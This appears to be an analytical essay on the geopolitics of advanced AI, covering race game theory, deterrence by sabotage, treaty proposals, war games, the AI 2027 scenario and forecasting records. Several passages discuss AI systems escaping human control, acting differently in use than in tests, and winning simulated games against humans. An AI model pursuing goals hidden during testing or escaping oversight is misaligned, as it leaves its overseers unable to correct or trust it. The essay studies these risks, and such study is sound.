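Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how a technological lead could become military power. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If AI produces a century of military invention in a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. At that rate, the six or seven months that now separate American and Chinese models would equal five or six years.

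The coalition also had its weapons in service, with trained crews. Sceptics such as the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories, and he considers economic growth of tens of per cent a year plausible. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in just over two and a half years, which is extraordinary by historical standards but slow for a state whose lead lasts months. A contest in building might also favour China, which by his account added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Cyberattacks don't require factories, so they are probably the quickest way to use a short lead.

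A nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it suddenly undermined nuclear deterrence, because rivals would interfere if they saw the threat building. Aschenbrenner thinks it could do this. Better sensors might find submarines, mouse-sized drones might disable missiles at their bases, and robot factories might turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile. Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods. The attacker would also have almost no room for error, since a country that lost 99% of its 300 warheads would still have three. No government could rehearse the full attack.

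Nuclear deterrence is therefore a strong objection when the target is the United States, China or Russia. It is much weaker for most other countries, which have no nuclear weapons and would depend on an ally to retaliate for them. Even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make a nuclear state quick to fire in a crisis.

### Outcomes short of domination

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which puts every rival at one state's mercy, from "subnuclear dominance", which leaves nuclear deterrence intact but lets a state subdue adversaries by other means. Their examples of such means include advanced drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A government with such a cyberweapon could gain leverage in a dispute over trade or territory by threatening to use it. The leverage might not last, since each threat gives the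 target a reason to find and repair the flaw the weapon exploits.

AI could also shift power through ordinary growth. If two equal economies grew at 6% and 3% a year, the faster-growing one would be nearly 80% larger after 20 years. Katzke and Futerman note that a state might gain more from spreading AI through its economy than from leading in its development, which would suit China, given its current emphasis on wide adoption. Growth need not be bad for the slower country. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could ease conflicts over scarce resources and that AI could help governments monitor arms agreements.

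A lasting surveillance state requires even less of a lead. Aschenbrenner argues that winning the race could give a ruler AI systems that check every citizen for dissent and robotic police that never disobey, so that neither a coup nor an uprising can succeed. But to control its own population, a government needs better AI than its domestic opponents have, and it can regulate what they have. A state a year behind the frontier could still do this. Chinese police used facial recognition that appeared to reduce unrest, and their software was primitive by today's standards.

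A country could come to depend on foreign AI without being threatened. Hendrycks and colleagues expect economies to rely on AI so heavily that switching it off would risk collapse. If a foreign company runs the systems, its government gains the power to cause that collapse, even if it never sought that power.

### When no government stays in control

All these outcomes depend on advanced AI doing what its owner wants. Developers reward behaviour during training because they can't write a goal directly into a model. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so a system that performs well in tests may act differently in use.

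Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways of losing control of AI. Automated research could accidentally advance faster than the safeguards. One person could deliberately release a capable agent without safeguards. Finally, even if no system malfunctions or is hostile, governments and companies could hand over one decision after another because their competitors do, until people no longer understand the systems well enough to take the decisions back.

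Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the case for racing, that a small lead in AI could lead to domination, should also expect a higher risk that nobody ends up in control. AI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities rose extremely fast, which is also when developers would have the least time to learn to control it. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's too.

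Estimates of that risk are judgements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They work at an institute that campaigns for a halt, but surveys of AI researchers also find substantial concern. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high. Fearon objects that nobody can usefully define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be likely even if it is hard to conceive of, as viruses once were.

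### A race between two states

A simple game shows how fear of a rival and fear of disaster interact. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Sole control of superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, sharing it 60, and control by the rival 0. A disaster, in which neither keeps control, is worth −200 to both. Its probability is d if both race and d/2 if only one does. If both hold back, they share. If both race and avoid disaster, each wins half the time, so each can expect:

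(1 − d) × 50 + d × (−200) = 50 − 250d

The same method gives a state's expected result in every case:

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| State races | 50 − 250d | 100 − 150d |
| State holds back | −100d | 60 |

If the probability of disaster, d, is below about 0.27, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to share. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If d is above one third, each does better by holding back whatever the other does. Between 0.27 and one third, each does best by matching its rival, so mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable.

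Now suppose that each state dislikes rival control enough to value it at −50. The chance of disaster below which a state would race against a racer rises from one third to one half. The threshold for racing against a state that holds back stays at 0.27, because there is then no danger of rival control. With a 40% chance of disaster, a state facing a racer can now expect −65 from racing and −80 from holding back. Both states may therefore race, even though each would have received 60 if both had held back.

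A state that fears rival control more also needs more trust in its rival before it should hold back. When d is 0.3 and rival control is worth 0, a state should hold back if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will too. When rival control is worth −50, it needs to be about 86% sure.

Whether one state racing alone is safer than two racing each other matters as much as how bad a disaster would be. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the shared catastrophe is. The game gives a similar result if one racer is as dangerous as two, because a state facing a racer then runs the same risk of disaster whatever it does. Its choice therefore depends on its chance of winning and not on the size of the disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue instead that self-interest could lead countries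 towards a moratorium.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, while chance sets its skill between 0 and µ. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and the probability that its system works equals its safety level. Otherwise the result is a disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e is its enmity towards the rival.

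On this scale, the two-state game has an enmity of one third, or one half when rival control is worth −50. For any value of rival control, enmity equals the level of risk below which a state would race against a rival that is racing. If rival control were as bad as a disaster, enmity would be 1 and a state would race against such a rival at any risk short of certainty.

When no team knows anyone's skill, not even its own, the model gives a simple formula for n teams. The chance of disaster is zero when µ is at least e × n, and otherwise:

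Chance of disaster = 1 − µ / (e × n)

The table applies the model to two teams with µ set to 0.5, so a team can gain more from skipping safety than from skill.

| Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 75% | 52% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

Raising enmity from one third to one half doubles the risk in the left-hand column, as does adding a third team at an enmity of one third. The inputs are invented, so the direction of each effect matters more than the percentages. Surprisingly, knowledge of rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Since testers now compare new models within weeks of release, the actual race is probably closest to the right-hand column. Openness about who is ahead could therefore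 increase the risk, even if inspections that prove restraint are beneficial.

### Five policies and a two-year lead

Governments could respond to these dangers in at least five ways, each of which depends on different assumptions.

| Policy | Checking on the rival | Warning time | What the rival wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the race | Little until the race is won | A lead of about two years | Domination if it wins, a deal if it loses |
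| Threaten sabotage | Spying that can identify a dangerous project | Enough to stop the project before it succeeds | Survival, and no monopoly for anyone else |
| Agree not to race | Imperfect inspection | Signs of a large project well before it finishes | Survival, and shared restraint over a race |
| Build with allies | Audits of chips and data centres | Years or decades | Access to chips, and eventually an agreement |
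| Stop | Tracking of nearly all AI chips | Enough to act before chips and methods spread | To avoid disaster more than to lead |

Aschenbrenner argues for winning the AI race partly on safety grounds. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months making sure its systems were under control, while one with a two-month lead could not. Once the United States had clearly won, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous AI. He thinks a treaty made before then would be unstable. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little, whereas a few months of cheating on AI might be decisive.

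The current US lead is much too short for this plan. The most dangerous period would also come just before victory, when the losing side has the most to gain from an attack. Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous". Rendall and colleagues add that he assumes Washington would use its lead to work on safety, but they find that the Trump administration has shown little interest in that goal.

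The promise of non-interference is the plan's best idea. If China's leaders believed it, they would fear American control less and have less reason to race. But no one could enforce the promise after the United States had won, so they would have to rely on American goodwill.

The plan also assumes that China is racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a racer as a state whose main aim in AI is to reach AGI before others. By that definition, Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. If the United States races because it assumes China is racing, it could cause China to start.

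### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect any great power to act to stop a rival from building a superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this standoff, a state would not try for a monopoly because it would know that others could sabotage its project.

The threats escalate in steps. Spies first find out what a rival is building. Insiders or hackers then sabotage its training data or weights, much as the Stuxnet program damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If that fails, the state launches cyberattacks on data centres' cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threatens targets unrelated to AI. A lab could do little to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build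 as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to make the steps known in advance, put data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects and disrupt them. A data centre is easy to see from space, but a dangerous training run is much harder to distinguish from one for the next commercial model, because the same lab may use the same chips for both. If automated research moved from useful to dangerous within months, a government would have to act on ambiguous evidence or risk acting too late. Destroying a data centre would also leave intact any copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

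Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than a threat to sabotage a rival's AI programme. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the nuclear threat is to punish an attack that has already happened. Sabotage has to come before the rival gains control of advanced AI, so each state must guess how much AI progress the other will tolerate.

The historical precedents don't settle whether the threat would work between equals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists sabotage of the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and the other two were far weaker than the United States. A closer parallel is the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not.

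Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Covert sabotage is more plausible than missile strikes. It would probably delay a project and make it somewhat less reliable, which is useful but a smaller effect than the theory predicts. If labs learned to block sabotage, states would be left with only the most dangerous threats.

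### Restraint by agreement

Katzke and Futerman share the premises of those who favour a race to superintelligence but argue against racing. If superintelligence would bring total victory, they argue, a race invites attack by the losing side, raises the chance of losing control of the AI and gives the winner's leaders unlimited power at home. They conclude that an informed government that wants to survive should prefer mutual restraint and race only if it expects its rival to.

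In their game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other state gets 0. (These payoffs follow their text; the printed table swaps two of the entries.) A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will, and even poor inspections could provide that much confidence. In the game with rival control at −50, the threshold was 86%. Their conclusion that imperfect verification is enough therefore depends on their assumption that a lone racer gains little, which Aschenbrenner disputes.

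They also argue that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI by its enormous data centres, without learning much about a country's other military secrets. This was more plausible in 2024. Commercial labs now build data centres that large for ordinary customers, so inspectors can no longer identify a project's purpose from size alone.

Scher and colleagues would avoid the problem through an agreement, which they have drafted, for a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so one small hidden cluster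 wouldn't matter much. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, and inspectors would interview scientists.

The plan requires more extensive verification than any of the others, because inspectors would have to find most of the world's AI chips, including those smuggled into China. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would give up abilities their armed forces want, and they call a treaty without verification toothless. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist, that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets and that everyone would go without some useful AI.

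Lack of warning time may be the bigger difficulty. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the slow end of that range, or in less than 14 months at the fast end. Once a dangerous model exists, no state can prove that it has deleted every copy, and a few chips may be enough to run it. A halt therefore has to begin before the danger is obvious. Barnett recommends preparing the means to impose one, such as chip tracking, even if governments never use them. This is easier to defend than an immediate ban because it does little harm if the fears prove wrong.

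### An allied project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier systems together with private companies in a few well-guarded facilities. An international agency would inspect data centres, and only countries that met its standards could import advanced chips. The project would start with a pilot, absorb the remaining frontier projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield expects the project to be more legitimate and less threatening than one run by a single state or company.

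Merging competitors should reduce the pressure to cut corners. In the race model, when no team's skill is known and enmity is one third, going from five teams to two lowers the risk of disaster from 70% to 25%. But a single project would be a better target for an attack. Belfield's argument from cost has also weakened. He expected a training run in 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which almost no company could afford, but large American technology companies together now spend that much in a year.

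Chips are also a weaker inducement than they were. Beijing has held up imports of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell, so it might refuse inspections and wait for Huawei's chips instead. To Beijing, an alliance of rich democracies building superintelligence together might look more threatening than the United States building it alone. After the June order cut them off, allies would also want firm rights, including a say over who may use the finished system, because otherwise they would be funding another country's advantage.

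### Abuse at home

The dangers of a rival's control also apply to control by a state's own government. Past rulers depended on soldiers and police officers, who could refuse an order or join a revolt. Robotic forces that obey one leader would remove that check in the United States as well as in China. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as their country would have over other states. A race increases the danger because speed and secrecy leave little room for public oversight.

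The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives this argument some support, because Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms only because it is a separate company with other customers. A single government project would include no outside company that could refuse. Private control is similarly dangerous, since the head of a leading lab could also try to seize power and doesn't have to win elections. Several competing labs, all subject to the law, are probably a better safeguard than either, though they also increase the number of teams racing to build advanced AI.

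Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AI development, but proposes safeguards in case it does. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what models are allowed to do. Staff could raise safety concerns through a protected channel, staff or leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project would have a plan for an internal power grab. These measures would help against carelessness and ordinary ambition, but would be much less useful if a president ignored the board and the people running the AI systems obeyed him.

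Katzke and Futerman suggest designing the AI system to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's ability to train such refusals into its models as a security risk. Officials who adopted the proposal would have to accept that risk.

Stopping development would reduce the danger of a superintelligent police state, but it would give governments new powers to monitor data centres and question researchers for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this carries some authoritarian risk, but judge it smaller than the risk on the present course. An allied project would let officials from several countries object if one government misused the system, but people in countries outside the alliance would still have no say in how it was used.

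## War games, scenarios and forecasts

A race model treats a government as a single player who compares payoffs and picks the largest. In a war game, people play the government, and they argue, misread intelligence and run out of time. A scenario writer works out a chain of events in advance, and a forecaster estimates the probability of a single event.

### War games

Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, which play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Facilitators work out the consequences of the teams' decisions, and a game takes four to five hours. After running 43 games over four years, the facilitators wrote up the recurring patterns. Teams often made international agreements on AI, but these tended to be fragile. Racing destabilised the simulated world,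 cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

Some of these facilitators also designed the game. Their recollections are good evidence of what players might do but poor evidence of how often real governments would do it. The choice of teams matters too. When more people turn up, the organisers can add another technology company, so usually nobody plays France or India.

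RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. Ten to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, spend two hours on a crisis that RAND has written. They usually play the president's senior security advisers and have two turns. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

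Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and saw a case for giving labs access to classified data. Those who most feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down Chinese AI, while those more afraid of the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues do not list nationalisation among their main findings. This is weak evidence against nationalisation, because the company in the script asks for help, so the players never had to deal with one that refused, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

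Nobody plays China in this exercise, so it can't test whether Beijing would launch such a programme or how it would respond to Washington. The script's numbers are also doubtful. At current prices for large clusters, $200 billion would buy 4 to 7 million chips, but Huawei's whole output for 2026 is about 1.5 million weaker ones. A real programme would probably run out of chips long before it ran out of money. Players did say they needed to judge whether the Chinese timetable was believable, which is a useful result regardless of how the script turned out.

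In another RAND scenario, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and players learn only in the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that across four runs, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. This is a serious problem for any plan to deter rivals by threatening sabotage, since a government could retaliate against a state that had done nothing.

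RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year, and the total is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. More runs show more reliably how such participants react to a given script, but they can't correct a mistake in the script. Donors who also fund work on AI risk partly fund the exercises, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

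Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members in an AI-related crisis. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. These exercises are closer to the situation of a dependent state, which has to cope with AI systems that others built.

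Two games run by the group behind the scenario AI 2027 show most clearly how much the rules matter. In one, the designers made the American government unusually competent and unusually worried about losing control of AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. China couldn't get even Brazil to back a counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose Washington. In the other game, the designers gave these traits to China instead, and the AIs won easily. China had less compute than the United States and nothing to offer an American side that refused to compromise. Missile strikes in that game destroyed data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important because each month's output was now a larger share of the world's compute.

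The second game began about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to find chips or allies. One of the organisers thought the Chinese side could also have played more boldly. Two games are too few to establish that only Washington could lead a pause, but they do show that a designer can largely decide the ending by choosing who starts with the chips and who is afraid.

### AI 2027 and its record

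AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes a race between two fictional labs, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. It has two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down. The table compares the scenario's main steps on state control with real events up to December 2026.

| Step and date in the scenario | What has happened | Mark |
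|---|---|---|
| China starts to nationalise AI research and pool its best researchers (mid-2026) | Small state stakes and reported travel limits, but the labs still compete | Partly |
| China sends most new chips to one secure zone (mid-2026) | Chips remain spread over many sites and owners | Not happened |
| China steals the leading American model's weights (February 2027) | No public case, though American agencies allege large-scale distillation | Not happened |
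| The United States answers with cyberattacks on DeepCent (February 2027) | None known | Not happened |
| Officials join a committee that manages OpenBrain (October 2027) | Model reviews, an access order and a voluntary accord, but no officials in management | Partly |
| The president gives rival labs' compute to OpenBrain (slowdown ending) | No such order | Not happened |

"Partly" in the first row is generous, because DeepSeek's founder still has voting control of the company and its researchers haven't merged with Moonshot's or Alibaba's. The scenario was much more accurate about the technical background. It gave China about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and put its best lab about six months behind, and estimates for 2026 are close to both figures. But those figures assumed little more than that the situation in 2025 would continue, whereas a merger of Chinese labs would have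 been a break from it.

Most of the later steps in the AI 2027 scenario aren't due yet, and progress so far has been slower than predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change that should have taken ten months took about 15. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Both estimates are the forecasters' assessments of their own predictions. An independent project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*, also follows each prediction and has a category for those that can't be tested yet.

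If politics and technology both moved at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, China's centralisation would have begun between late August 2026 and mid-January 2027. The theft would come between April and November 2027, and the joint committee in 2028. The absence of a theft so far is therefore almost no evidence against the scenario, but the fact that China has not yet centralised is starting to count against it. However, there is no strong reason to expect politics to keep pace with technology. A government can react early out of fear, or late because its ministries disagree.

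Even a scenario that gets the direction right is unlikely to come true in full. If each of the six steps in the table had a 70% chance given the ones before it, all six would happen only about 12% of the time. AI 2027 was meant to describe the single most likely course of events, which can still be improbable.

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it. This is much closer to the actual situation in late 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places in a leading ranking. A president who seized one lab in this scenario would still face two others whose systems were nearly as capable, and would have to control all three to have sole command of the most advanced AI.

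*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight futures that vary in how centralised AGI development is. In RAND's summary, centralised development could empower the United States in "The New '90s", while decentralised development could empower its rivals, especially China, in "Cold War 2". In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction.

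A set of scenarios like this can be useful even if none of them comes true. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* recommends testing each policy against several futures to find those that work in all of them. Storing open-weight models, for example, would help a dependent state in either "Cold War 2" or "The New '90s". The method fails if the set leaves out what actually happens. CFG thinks scenarios without disruption are unlikely, but by late 2026 AI had not yet had large effects on output or employment.

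### Forecasts on capability

Forecasters on the LEAP panel answer questions with a fixed date and a measurable result. They include AI experts and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared these and other forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

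| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 | OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

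The revenue figures are annual rates. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most but still far too low. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or jobs by now.

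FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting group that worked on the timelines behind AI 2027, had expected slower progress than AI 2027 did, partly because it thought governments would intervene. Governments did intervene in 2026, but so far they have not slowed AI down much. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and the hold on GPT-5.6's public release lasted about two weeks.

### Forecasts on national control

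A good record of predicting AI capabilities is poor evidence of skill in predicting which government will control AI. Forecasters can extrapolate from past test scores, but they have no comparable trend for seizures of AI labs. Hanania argues similarly in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who correctly predicted that AI would improve quickly haven't thereby shown that they are right to predict that it will transform the world.

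Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock's complaint that people who warn of AI disaster treat politics as stable and leaders as sensible. Mock exaggerates when he says almost all their predictions were wrong, since many of those about AI capability were right or too cautious. His complaint about politics has some merit. In AI 2027, Washington grows steadily closer to the leading lab, but in 2026 the Pentagon expelled Anthropic from defence work while the NSA was reportedly using its best model.

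Superforecasters have the best record on geopolitics but did worst on AI, and forecasting a government takeover requires knowledge of both. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a takeover if AI progresses quickly and 5% if it doesn't, and thinks quick progress is 20% likely. The overall forecast is 10%. If the correct figure for quick progress was 80%, the forecast should have been 25%, even with the same political judgements. Any forecast of state control from before 2026 may therefore be too low because it underestimated the speed of AI progress.

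The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecaster's skill. "Will the United States nationalise a lab?" could refer to a 5% shareholding, control through the Defense Production Act or full ownership. The answer to "Will China catch up?" depends on the test used. If the test had been whether the best Chinese open-weight model was within five points of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, the answer would have been yes on 26 October 2026 and no the next day, because the firm had changed the tests in its index.

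Aschenbrenner's prediction of a formal American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 is hard to score because it is unclear what would count as such a project. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard published two years after his essays of the same name, found growing national-security involvement but no project, and marked the prediction as open. If Congress funded the $46 billion of government-owned AI infrastructure that the Pentagon has requested, people would disagree about whether that was the project he predicted.

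A single outcome also can't show who forecast well. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of a takeover is 20%, a forecaster who says 20% scores 0.04 when nothing happens, and one who says 10% scores 0.01. The worse forecast therefore gets the better score four times out of five. It would take about 250 separate questions of this kind, more than there are frontier labs, to tell the two forecasters apart with much confidence.

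### Agreement and disagreement among the methods

War gamers, scenario writers and forecasters broadly agree that governments will become more involved as AI becomes more useful for security. The events of 2026 support this view. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some people do more than one of these jobs. Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027 and helps grade it, and his group also runs the war games.

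The war games and scenarios differ most on deals. Intelligence Rising teams often reached agreements while the race was still under way. In AI 2027, the United States and China make a treaty only after both have superhuman systems. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario built around an international agreement to hold AI back before that point. Which course is taken depends mostly on what leaders in Washington and Beijing will want and whether they will believe each other, which technical trends cannot predict.

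A forecast gives a probability, but only for the question as worded and on the day it was made. A scenario describes one possible path without giving its probability. War game results are the easiest to misuse because they look like frequencies. If players nationalised a lab in 30 out of 40 games, the chance of nationalisation would be about 75% in the world the designers invented, but nobody has a method for converting that figure into a real-world probability.
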